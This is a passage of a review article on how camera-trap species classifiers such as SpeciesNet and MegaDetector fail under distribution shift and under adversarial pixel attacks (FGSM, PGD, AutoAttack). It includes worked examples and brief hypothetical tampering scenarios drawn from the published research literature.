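# Adversarial robustness of wildlife image classifiers in ecological monitoring

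## How camera traps identify species, and where an input can be tampered with

A camera trap is an unattended camera, usually fixed to a tree, that photographs whatever triggers its motion or heat sensor. Ecologists use camera traps to learn which animals live in a place and how their numbers change. Wildlife agencies use the results to manage deer and elk, and some rangers get a photograph on their phones within minutes of a rhinoceros or a stranger walking past. A project with a few hundred cameras can collect millions of photographs, far more than its staff can look through. Many projects therefore now use neural networks for the first sorting. These programs learn to identify animals from photographs that people have already labelled by species.

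Neural networks make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause them deliberately. Researchers have made other kinds of image classifier give wrong labels by altering photographs too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right label despite such tampering. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a camera-trap system in working use, so any assessment of the danger has to rely on the design of these systems and on experiments with related models.

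### From trigger to survey table

When a leopard walks past a camera trap in Kenya at night, the movement of its warm body triggers a burst of photographs over a few seconds. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement. Wind-blown vegetation also triggers the camera, and *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that about 70% of photographs are empty. It proposed using a general model to find the animal and a second model to identify the species, an approach many later tools share.

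On most projects, somebody collects the cameras' memory cards after weeks or months, then uploads the photographs or posts a hard drive. Cellular cameras send each picture soon after taking it. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, software for cellular cameras that five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya run on their own computers. It accepts pictures as email attachments or over FTP, an old protocol for copying files between computers.

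The first model to process the file is a detector, which finds animals, people and vehicles in an image and draws boxes around them. MegaDetector, the best-known detector for camera traps, gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the project picks a cut-off. Microsoft's *MegaDetector* guide suggests a cut-off of 0.15 to 0.3 for animals, which is low enough to miss few of them but also leaves some boxes around bushes and patches of light. *MEWC* (Brook, Buettel and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow from Tasmania with a default of 0.20. Photographs without a box go into a folder named "blank", where people can still check them for missed animals. The software crops each detected animal to its box and resizes the crop to 600 by 600 pixels.

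The crop then goes to a classifier, a model that assigns a species, or a broader group, to an image or a cropped part of one. SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images, has 2,498 categories. Most are animals at one taxonomic level or another, and a few are labels such as "blank" and "vehicle". Cropping helps a good deal. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, found that it raised the macro-average F1 score by around 25% on a very large dataset. (F1 combines how many of a species' photographs the model catches with how often it is right when it names that species; the macro average gives a rare species the same weight as a common one.)

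The detector and the classifier can disagree, so SpeciesNet settles the final label by a sequence of rules. In Google's *SpeciesNet* documentation they run roughly as follows:

1. If the detector reports a person or vehicle with high confidence, that becomes the label, whatever the classifier's output.
2. If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector has found next to nothing, the label is "blank". Above a score of 0.99, "blank" stands regardless of the detector.
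3. If the user has supplied a country and the top species is on the list of exclusions for it, the software substitutes a broader group that the list allows. Google's term for this is geofencing.
4. If no species scores well enough, the software moves up the taxonomic tree to a genus, family or higher group that does. This is rollup.
5. Failing all of these, the label is "animal" if the detector's box is reasonably confident, and "unknown" if it is not.

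Wildlife Insights (2020), the online platform where SpeciesNet began, announced a cut-off of 0.65 for naming a species. Suppose the classifier gives the leopard crop 0.40 for leopard and 0.30 for serval, a smaller spotted cat. Neither score reaches the cut-off, but both species belong to the cat family and their scores add up to 0.70, so rollup gives the photograph the label "Felidae".

A person may or may not then check the model's output. Birch and Morris report that at the Idaho Department of Fish and Game, SpeciesNet labels the images first and people verify its labels. The makers of Timelapse, a program for reviewing camera-trap photographs, advise against accepting a model's labels without checking them unless the project can tolerate the error rate. But the labour saving comes largely from photographs that nobody opens. When Beery and colleagues ran an early MegaDetector over 4.8 million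 Idaho images, it removed about 80% of them from manual review. An expert may well see a photograph with the wrong species name if it is in the review queue, but is very unlikely to see an animal filed as "blank".

This weakness is worse in alert systems, because a missed animal produces no message for anyone to question. Their labels can also have direct physical effects. At one of the Kenyan sites that Fergus lists, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community.

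In an ordinary survey, the Tasmanian software produces a table with one row per photograph, and the ecologist condenses the rows into a record of the sites and dates at which each species appeared. Ecologists use that record to estimate measures such as occupancy, the proportion of surveyed sites where a species is present. The leopard's burst of photographs becomes a single entry for one site and one night. An attacker who alters only one photograph from the burst therefore probably achieves nothing, because the neighbouring frames still show a leopard.

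### Current versions, accuracy and open weights

The name MegaDetector covers two lines of models. Dan Morris, who developed the versions up to 5 while at Microsoft, maintains one line independently. Its newest release, v1000, dates from July 2025. In the MegaDetector user guide, the developers rate one v1000 variant, "redwood", as their most accurate model and v5a, from 2022, as the most studied and used. Microsoft maintains the other line, which is at version 6. Microsoft's *Model Zoo* lists nine variants, the smallest of which can run on a laptop without a graphics card.

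The 82.9% "animal recall" that Microsoft gives for the best version 6 variant almost certainly doesn't mean that the detector missed one animal in six. Microsoft's *Model Zoo and Release Schedules* labels the same column mAR, mean average recall, which normally also penalizes a detector for boxes that fit badly. Version 5a scores 81.7 on it. Fergus's test is a better guide to whether the detector found the animal at all. He used 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, each with a known animal in it. A version 6 variant found an animal in 98.4% of them, and version 5a, running inside SpeciesNet, in 97.7%.

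The SpeciesNet software package and the model inside it have separate version numbers. Fergus used package 5.0.5 with model 4.0.3a, which classifies cropped images; model 4.0.3b classifies whole images. The default detector is still MegaDetector v5a. Birch and Morris report that on camera-trap projects held back from training, SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the images that contained animals, named a species 83% of the time, and was right in 94.5% of those cases. Multiplying the last two figures gives a correct species name for about 78% of animal photographs.

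On the African photographs the equivalent figure was 53%. SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of images, but those names were right 93.6% of the time, nearly as often as in Google's own test. For another 31.7% of images it gave a correct but coarser label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus, who also built the regional model that scored highest in the comparison, at 90%, counted coarse labels as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. An ecologist sorting a survey would judge SpeciesNet less harshly. Still, a species can largely disappear from the species-level records even if the model rarely names the wrong animal.

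Anyone can download the weights of both models, which are the numbers that a network learns in training and that determine its output. A November 2026 copy of the project page, in Ecosyste.ms' *SpeciesNet* entry, links directly to both sets of SpeciesNet weights and to MegaDetector's, and gives the SpeciesNet licence as Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use. It also lists eight regional versions that other groups have made by fine-tuning SpeciesNet, or training it further, on local photographs. Open weights let a field team in a remote park run the model on a laptop without sending pictures abroad, but they also give an attacker an exact copy to test attacks on.

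### Adversarial inputs, ordinary errors and distribution shift

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately made or altered so that a model gives a wrong output. An example would be a copy of the leopard photograph with its pixels adjusted until SpeciesNet outputs "serval".

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three brightness values, usually between 0 and 255. With ε = 4, a value of 100 in the leopard's fur may end up anywhere from 96 to 104. In symbols, if *x* is the photograph, *y* its correct label and *f* the model, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

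f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

A small ε keeps the picture looking the same to a person.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. For example, someone could download SpeciesNet and calculate which pixels of a leopard photo to change. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and either queries the model or attacks a substitute. The attacker might upload hundreds of slightly different leopard photos to an identification website and watch the labels, or attack the public SpeciesNet in the hope that the same photo fools a project's private, fine-tuned version.

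Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier identifies 90 of 100 leopard photographs correctly, but only 12 after an attack with a budget of ε = 4, its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 12%. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, because a stronger attack can lower it.

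Most wrong labels are ordinary errors rather than the result of an attack. Kaburia, Weinstein and Andrianina report in *An Evaluation of SpeciesNet on Leopard Classification* that a SpeciesNet classifier recognised 72% of leopards but only 37% of servals. Such errors occur between animals that look alike, often in poor light. Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data that is not intended as an attack, such as a new forest with new backgrounds and unfamiliar species. It may account for much of SpeciesNet's low accuracy in the Malawian woodland, which Fergus measured at 34%.

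Ordinary error, distribution shift and an attack can all produce the same wrong label, but they differ in who chose the photograph, and that affects which safeguards work. Microsoft advises projects with unusual photographs to label a small sample by hand and measure how many animals the detector misses. This is sound advice against ordinary error and distribution shift, which affect enough photographs to turn up in a sample. But an attacker can pick the ten photographs that matter out of a million, and a random check of 1,000 then has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

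### Four points of access

An attacker can interfere with the scene, the camera, the stored or transmitted file, or the training data.

An attacker can interfere with the scene without access to any computer, by standing in front of the camera, perhaps in a jacket with a printed pattern, or by leaving an object there. The attack has to work at whatever distance and in whatever light the sensor fires. The budget ε is not a useful measure of such a change, because the jacket replaces some pixels entirely and leaves the rest unchanged. A cruder attack, which nobody seems to have tried, would exploit SpeciesNet's first rule. If the detector classified a life-size cardboard figure beside a trail as a person with high confidence, every animal photograph from that camera would be labelled "human".

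Illegal hunters have the most obvious reason to interfere. There is some evidence, though thin, that they have cause to fear cameras. Fergus mentions case reports from Uganda and the United Kingdom in which cameras recorded poaching and prosecutions followed, but the reports remain unpublished for security reasons. The idea that any hunter has tried to fool the model is hypothetical, and avoiding or smashing the camera is easier.

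To tamper with the camera itself, an attacker has to find it and handle it. They might put a sticker on the lens, turn the camera towards the sky, swap the memory card or steal the camera. Fergus notes that theft and vandalism are a widespread problem in camera trapping, and some stolen cameras went on transmitting pictures of the thieves. A thief could also point a stolen camera at photographs of a rare animal so that it reports them as though from its old site, though this too is hypothetical. When a camera runs a model on board, a remote reviewer may be unable to check its labels. In a system that researchers tried in Gabon, a small computer attached to the camera sent only the labels by satellite, without the pictures.

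Small pixel changes are easiest to make in the image file, where the attacker can set each value exactly. The attacker must be able to change or replace the file before the model reads it, which could mean access to a memory card, a hard drive sent by post, a mailbox or a cloud folder. Trap Tracker RT keeps emailed pictures if the subject line contains a registered camera's token, so anyone who learned the address and the token could presumably submit pictures in that camera's name. The model can also receive a faulty file by accident. An early version of the software read a photograph one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the partial image and raised no alert.

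Somebody with that much access could also delete the photograph or edit the survey table, but altering the pixels leaves no gap in the archive, and anyone who reruns the model gets the same wrong label. Hypothetically, a contractor surveying land for a developer might want to hide a protected species, and an opponent of the development might want to make one appear. Hiding an animal is much easier, and works as long as nobody opens the photograph. To invent one, the attacker must choose a species that geofencing allows and hope that nobody checks the photograph behind a notable record, because a small ε leaves the picture looking the same. An attacker who expects an expert to check needs a fabricated photograph instead.

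Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change its later behaviour, which an attacker can do without touching the survey in question. Wildlife Insights hosts roughly 200 million images with labels that people have verified. Birch and Morris explain that SpeciesNet helps users label their images, some of which are then used to train SpeciesNet. An attacker would need a contributor's account or a role in verification, and would have to get doctored or mislabelled images past any later curation. Brook and colleagues warn that local accuracy suffers when a platform automatically trains on users' labels without checking them first, though they have honest mistakes in mind. A few hundred bad images would make little difference among 65 million, but they might matter for a rare species with only a few hundred good ones. A trafficker might want the next version of a model to overlook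 pangolins everywhere, though that motive is also hypothetical. The documented abuse of conservation data relies on the data being accurate. Fergus cites cases in which poachers and collectors used published locations of rare species to find them.

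## Early deep-learning studies on camera-trap images and their failures at new sites

Most published evidence on how camera-trap classifiers fail comes from tests without deliberate attacks. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers showed that neural networks could identify the animals in camera-trap photographs nearly as accurately as volunteers. They also found that such networks often did much worse on photographs from new sites, apparently because they had learned features of the background as well as of the animals.

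### The first studies, 2016 to 2020

Snapshot Serengeti made much of the early work possible. The project runs 225 camera traps in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, and its public dataset contains 3.2 million images of 48 species. Volunteers labelled the images online, and they named the right species 96.6% of the time in a sample that experts checked.

Gómez, Salazar and Vargas (2016), in *Towards Automatic Wild Animal Monitoring*, tested networks of different depths on 26 of the dataset's categories. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and in most cases retrained only the final layer. Even the deepest networks did poorly on the original, unbalanced set of photographs, which had over 200,000 of wildebeest and about 1,200 of jackals. Accuracy was still below 70% when every species had 1,000 training images. It reached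 82.9% when they kept only pictures with the animal in the foreground, and 88.9%, the figure in the paper's abstract, when a person had already located the animal and cropped the picture around it by hand.

Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, kept all 48 species and did not crop the images. One network separated empty photographs from non-empty ones with 96.8% accuracy, and others identified the species in the non-empty ones. On an expert-labelled test set, the best single network identified the species correctly in 93.8% of images, and an average of nine networks did so in 94.9%. Because a network can memorise near-identical frames, the team kept each burst of photographs together in either the training set or the test set. They do not describe separating the cameras in this way, so the test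 photographs presumably showed many of the same trees and rocks as the training photographs.

The overall figure is also a poor guide to accuracy on rare animals. Wildebeest, zebra and Thomson's gazelle made up 63% of the bursts with an animal in them, while the zorilla, a striped polecat, had only 17 bursts. Accuracy on rhinoceroses rose from close to zero to roughly 80% after the team repeated the few rhinoceros pictures many times during training.

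Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, trained a classifier on camera-trap images from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They randomly split 111,467 images of the 20 most abundant species into training (85%), tuning (5%) and testing (10%) sets. Accuracy was 87.5% overall, ranging from 95.2% for civets to 54.3% for reedbuck, a medium-sized antelope.

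The largest of these early efforts was MLWIC2, a software package that lets biologists run and train such networks with little programming. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained its species model on images from 18 studies in ten American states (*Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, 2020). They removed some images of the most common animals (51% of the original images showed cattle), which left 2.98 million images in 58 species or groups, plus a category for empty frames. They held back a random 10% for testing, and the model labelled 96.8% of those images correctly.

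None of the four papers reports a test on adversarial inputs. Norouzzadeh and colleagues came closest by randomly cropping, mirroring, brightening and darkening the training images, partly to make the network resistant to small changes. But resistance to random changes is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, who can search through many possible changes for one that causes an error.

### Which images people need not check

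Norouzzadeh and colleagues also worked out how much of the labelling a project could hand over to the networks. The final layer of such a network turns a raw score *z* for each species into a number between 0 and 1, using a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The numbers for all species add up to 1, and the highest is the network's confidence in its answer. The team found that the network matches the volunteers' accuracy of 96.6% on images where its confidence is above 0.43. If the network gives a picture 0.60 for impala, the project accepts the label, but if its best guess gets only 0.35, a person looks at the picture.

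This cut-off let the network handle 97.2% of the photographs with animals in them. For the empty ones the team set no cut-off at all. They assumed that volunteers would be 96.6% accurate on that task too, and their network already did slightly better. Since 75% of the images were empty, the share that people need not check came to

75% × 100% + 25% × 97.2% = 99.3%.

They estimated that this would have saved more than eight years of full-time work. A more cautious project could require 99% confidence. At that threshold, the species labels were 99.8% accurate, but the network labeled only 66.1% of the animal photographs.

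The scheme works well against ordinary errors as long as wrong answers tend to have low scores, as they did on these test images. It doesn't catch wrong answers with high scores, which a deliberate pixel attack can produce, or animals in images that the first network has labeled empty.

### What the networks relied on

Gómez and colleagues had already noticed one misleading cue when their network labelled a young buffalo as a hyena. The picture came from a damaged camera and apparently lacked colour. Nearly all the hyena pictures in the training data were grey, because the cameras mostly caught hyenas at night. The team thought the network had learned to label any grey picture of a roughly hyena-shaped animal as a hyena.

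Miao and colleagues looked for such cues systematically. One of their tools was Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which shows the parts of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. The networks in these studies pass a photograph through successive layers of filters. Early filters respond to edges, and later ones to larger patterns such as stripes or a snout. Each filter *k* in the last of these layers produces a coarse map, *Aᵏ*, of where its pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a species, *y*, would rise if the map became slightly stronger at each position. It averages this over the map's *Z* positions to get a weight for the filter, then adds up the weighted maps and drops any negative values:

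αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose the network labels a picture "nyala", an antelope with thin white stripes. If a filter for white stripes contributed strongly to that label, it gets a large weight, and the heat map is bright over the animal's flank. Because the map is coarse, Miao and colleagues combined it with a second method that traces influence back to individual pixels. Used alone, that method also highlighted tree branches in the nyala picture.

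The results for single pictures were mostly reassuring. The network recognised baboons by their faces and tails. It recognised impala by the dark streaks on the rump, which people also use, and by some black spots between the hind legs and the belly, which the usual human descriptions don't mention. Four of the authors compared the network's features with the ones people use, on nine pictures per species, and found an average overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this comparison "relatively informal".

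A separate analysis was less reassuring, because it found that some filters responded to the surroundings rather than the animal. For each species, the team used 6,000 training images to find the five filters whose responses were most informative about whether that species was present, then collected the image patches that activated each filter most strongly. For porcupines, the most informative filter responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the porcupine training images, and the second responded to quills. One of the five reedbuck filters responded mainly to a single background, because one camera had taken a large share of the reedbuck images.

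The network classified 89.2% of porcupines correctly, so its test score would not have revealed that it was using palms in the background. The random split put photographs from the same cameras in both the training and test data, and wherever porcupines appeared with palms in both, the palms helped the network identify them. Miao and colleagues warn that such a link between background and species could disappear as soon as a project adds more cameras.

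Their analysis shows that a filter responds to palms and that palms and porcupines tend to appear together in the data, but they did not remove the palms to see whether the label changed.

### The watering fountain in Texas

A study in Texas did remove the suspected object. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department had set up cameras about three metres from small solar-powered water fountains, which attracted birds and other animals. Every camera pointed at a fountain. Of the 23,429 images in the study's main labelled set, only 1,582 contained an animal.

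Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020), in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, first tried networks from two published projects, including Norouzzadeh and colleagues' Serengeti work. These networks detected animals in nearly all the empty photographs. The team then trained networks on images from a 2018 competition that showed animals and landscapes more like those in Texas, but these networks also mostly produced false alarms.

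The fountain was in every picture, so the researchers suspected that the networks were classifying it as an animal. To check, they erased the fountain from photographs without animals, using an inpainting program, which fills a gap in a picture with plausible surroundings. The networks then began to classify these photographs correctly as empty.

This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the background and the networks' answer changed with it. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported how many photographs switched and whether erasing something else of the same size had a similar effect. The networks were also tested at a site that was new to them, and a network trained on many pictures of fountains would presumably learn to ignore them.

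When the team trained new networks on randomly chosen local photographs from Texas, the networks reacted to shadows moving across the site during the day and again produced mainly false alarms. The team solved this by choosing empty photographs from all times of day, so that the training data covered the whole range of shadows. On photographs from the same three sites that had supplied its training data, the final daytime network found 87% of the animals and correctly identified 96% of the empty photographs. Statistical tests confirmed that the presence of an animal contributed significantly to the system's decisions.

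Zhong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Automatic Wildlife Recognition Model Design Method Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, tried to measure and reduce a network's dependence on the background. Shortcut learning means learning a simple rule, such as "palms mean porcupine", that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The researchers used photographs of six species from a nature reserve in Inner Mongolia. They drew a box around each animal, computed a Grad-CAM heat map, and calculated the share of the total heat inside the box.

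To weaken the link between animal and place, they cut animals out of their photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds. They also blanked out random rectangles of background. Pasting worked better than blanking, and the two together worked best, with an accuracy of 91.23%. With both, only 44.71% of the heat in the heat maps fell inside the boxes around the animals. Some of the rest is probably blur, since the heat maps are coarse and an animal's box may be small, but the network was evidently still using the background.

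### Accuracy at new locations

A classifier that depends on the background should do worse wherever the background changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona made this problem prominent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They trained networks on photographs from some camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested them on photographs from the same locations and from others nearby. Error rates were far higher at the new locations.

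Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, measured the drop in accuracy at new locations on a dataset about the size an ordinary project might collect. Parks Canada gave them 47,279 images from 36 locations in Alberta, in 55 categories of animals and human activity. They first split the images at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, and the best of six networks labelled 95.6% correctly. They then split the images by location, training on 80% of the locations and testing on the rest, and repeated this five times so that each location was in the test set once. The same type of network averaged 68.7% on these unfamiliar locations.

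Part of that gap arose because the first test split the photographs at random, even though the cameras took them in bursts of five, one second apart. For any test photograph, the chance that the other four also landed in the test set was about 1 in 10,000, so nearly every test photograph had a close copy in the training data. Splitting by location removed these copies as well as the familiar backgrounds. It also left some species with few or no training images, because they occurred at only a few of the sites. Not all of the drop is therefore due to unfamiliar backgrounds, but 68.7% is still the more useful figure for an ecologist placing a camera at a new site.

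Tabak and colleagues tested MLWIC2 on four North American datasets that were not used to train it. The "top five" column gives the share of images whose correct label was among the model's five highest-ranked predictions.

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, USA | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
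| ENA24, USA | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri Camera Traps, USA | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

Beery, Van Horn and Perona had introduced the Caltech images. The model was 96.8% accurate on data from its own 18 studies, but a user could not have predicted from that figure whether to expect Saskatchewan's result or Missouri's. Tabak and colleagues recommend that projects with poor results train a new model on their own photographs. They also found that accuracy on outside data rose with the number of datasets in the training set, which suggests that a wider variety of backgrounds helps.

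Separating empty photographs from the rest transferred more easily to new sites. A second MLWIC2 model, which did only that, was between 90.6% and 94.1% accurate on datasets from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand, although all its training images came from the United States. Even this simpler task can fail badly at a site with an unfamiliar object in every frame, as the Texas fountains show.

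Current systems crop out much of the background and are trained on far more data, but they still have trouble at new sites. In Fergus's African test, however, SpeciesNet gave vague labels more often than wrong ones.

### Accuracy at the same camera over time

A classifier can also fail at the sites it was trained on, because those sites change. When Moallem and colleagues trained a version of their Texas system on images from July 2017 and tested it on images from 2019, its performance deteriorated. They attributed this to changes in the background, such as new vegetation and displaced rocks, buckets and pieces of cardboard. Any of these could be enough to change the model's decision.

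Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied change over time on a much larger scale. They collected photographs from 546 cameras in 17 public datasets. Each camera had more than 1,000 images spread over at least six months, which the team divided into periods of about 30 days. They used MegaDetector to draw boxes around the animals, then cropped the photographs to those boxes, enlarged by 50% to keep some of the background in the tests.

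Jeon and colleagues mainly tested BioCLIP 2, a classifier that was trained on images and text about living things and can identify over 800,000 species. They first used it without training it on local images, but gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. They calculated its accuracy for each species and averaged the results, so that high accuracy on common species could not hide failures on rare ones. This average was above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. They regard how a project could predict which of these groups its camera belongs to as an open question.

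The obvious remedy is to train the model further on local photographs. The team tested this in chronological order, as a real project would have to do it. They trained on everything a camera had recorded up to the end of one period, tested on the next, and repeated this for later periods. With ordinary training methods, the extra training often made the model worse. Accuracy fell at all 20 cameras for which they list results, from an average of 75.8% without local training to 53.2% with it. At one camera it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

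Jeon and colleagues give two main reasons. A camera records only the animals that walk past, so one month's photographs may contain hundreds of one species and very few of another, and a model that adapts to them gets worse at identifying the other species. The mix of species and the background then change the next month. The team got better results by adjusting only a small part of the model and giving rare species more weight during training. This raised the average at the same 20 cameras to 82.2%, but results at some of them were still slightly worse than with no local training.

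Such large swings in accuracy also make tampering harder to notice. If a change of season can lower a camera's accuracy by 20 percentage points, a similar drop is weak evidence of tampering, and an attacker who wanted to hide a few animals would cause a much smaller drop.

### Unaltered photographs that defeat classifiers

Classifiers reliably mislabel some unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 of these for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded a large number of pictures in 200 of ImageNet's categories, discarded every picture that a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled correctly, and picked clear, recognisable images from the rest. One shows a fox squirrel, which the network labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence.

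The candidate pictures came from the photo site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings and identify the species. The collection therefore includes wildlife photographs, but iNaturalist's users mostly take theirs by hand and choose what to photograph. None of the networks in the study was a camera-trap classifier.

The name stretches the usual meaning of "adversarial", since the researchers selected the pictures but did not change them. Because of this selection, the failure rate on the collection does not measure how often such pictures turn up in ordinary use. The result for DenseNet-121 is more informative. The researchers had not used this network to choose the pictures, yet it got only about 2% of them right, so it evidently shared many weaknesses with the network they had used.

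Hendrycks and colleagues found that some of these weaknesses involved the background. Classifiers associated leaf-covered branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys and snow with shovels, much as the Gorongosa network associated palms with porcupines. The squirrel also shows a limit of confidence cut-offs, since its 99% score would pass the 43% cut-off from the Serengeti study and almost any other a project might choose.

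### From background dependence to attack

If a classifier uses the background, an attacker can change its output without going near the animal. They could cause false alarms by placing an object in front of the camera, as the Texas fountain did. They might also hide a species by clearing away the plants it usually appears with, though none of these studies tried that.

It is tempting to go further and treat poor accuracy at new sites as a sign that a classifier would also give way to small pixel changes. A simplified example shows why this does not follow. Suppose a classifier decides between porcupine and warthog by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, and a positive total means porcupine. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the total can move by at most

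ε × (sum of the weights on the animal + sum of the weights on the background),

with every weight counted as positive. The label changes only if this movement is larger than the original total.

Two such classifiers can depend equally on the background and still differ in how robust they are on the same photograph. Suppose both have 40% of their weight on the background and give the photograph a total of 10, and the attacker's budget is ε = 4. If the first classifier's weights add up to 1, the attacker can move its total by at most 4, and the label stays "porcupine". If the second classifier's weights add up to 5, the attacker can move its total by as much as 20, which is enough to change the label to "warthog". A third classifier with no weight on the background could be as vulnerable as the second, because the attacker can also change the animal's pixels.

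The distinction also applies to real networks, though they are far more complicated than a weighted sum. A heat map shows which parts of a picture influence the answer, but not how much the picture must change to reverse it. Accuracy at a new site is an average over photographs that nobody chose, while robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change an attacker can find for each photograph.

The two weaknesses may still have a common cause, since in both cases the network responds to features that a person would ignore. Researchers could test this by attacking the same classifier before and after training that reduces its dependence on the background, such as training with Zhong and colleagues' pasted animals. If the second version were harder to fool at the same ε, low accuracy at new sites would be a useful warning sign of vulnerability to attack.

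## Small pixel changes that make an image classifier name the wrong animal

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the network's output, using much the same mathematics that trained it. An attacker with SpeciesNet's weights can use this calculation to choose which pixels to change so that the model labels a leopard "serval".

### The fast gradient sign method

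During training, software measures how wrong a network's answer is with a number called the loss, which is low when the correct species gets a high score. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the gradient for each pixel value instead, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

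The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, write it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where *x* is the photograph, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *J* the loss. The term ∇ₓ J is the gradient for every pixel value, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. With ε = 4, a value of 100 in the leopard's fur becomes 104 if raising it would increase the loss, and 96 if lowering it would. The method ignores how steep the gradient is. Since the budget limits each value separately, the attacker may as well use all of it on every value.

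A weighted-sum classifier like the one for porcupines and warthogs shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs, and its total is the margin by which "leopard" beats "serval". Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Image software usually rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so a budget of two brightness levels becomes ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078. If the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, the margin falls by

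150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

A leopard that was ahead by 1.0 is now behind by 0.18, and the label changes to "serval".

If the attacker had chosen each direction by tossing a coin, nearly all the changes would have cancelled out. The typical movement (one standard deviation) would be

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003,

which is 388 times smaller. Random noise of this size would essentially never flip the label.

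The confidence cut-offs in camera-trap software make the attack slightly harder. If leopard and serval are the only serious candidates, softmax turns the original margin of 1.0 into a confidence of 0.73 for leopard. After the attack, serval has 0.55 and leopard 0.45. Neither reaches the Wildlife Insights cut-off of 0.65, so rollup would label the image "Felidae". The attack has removed the leopard from the species-level records without adding a serval. With a budget of three brightness levels instead of two, the serval's confidence rises to 0.68 and the software names the wrong species.

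### Projected gradient descent

One step is the best possible attack on this simple classifier because its weights are the same for every image. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so partway through the step.

Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the rule as

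x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ),

where *t* counts the steps and α is the size of each step. "Clip" moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a small random change. Suppose the pixel in the leopard's fur starts at 100, with ε = 4 and α = 1. The random start might put it at 102, and two steps up would take it to 104. A third step up would leave it there, but if the gradient had reversed by then, it would go back to 103.

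Researchers who want a reliable figure for robust accuracy often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that shift the model's scores toward a wrong label.

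### A test on camera-trap classifiers

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) ran AutoAttack on research models trained on camera-trap photographs. No comparable test of MegaDetector, SpeciesNet, BioCLIP or the Snapshot Serengeti networks seems to exist.

The photographs came from iWildCam, a dataset with 182 species labels. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, has training photographs from more than 200 cameras and test photographs from other cameras. Corso and colleagues also studied two unrelated tasks, identifying land use in satellite images and cancer in tissue samples. Across all three tasks, they assessed 234 existing models and 287 they trained themselves.

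For each model, they attacked 128 images with a budget of ε = 3/255. They took these images from the same distribution as the training data so that unfamiliar sites would not affect the result. A model's score was its accuracy under attack divided by its ordinary accuracy. A model that got 80% of ordinary photographs right and 20% of attacked ones would score 0.25.

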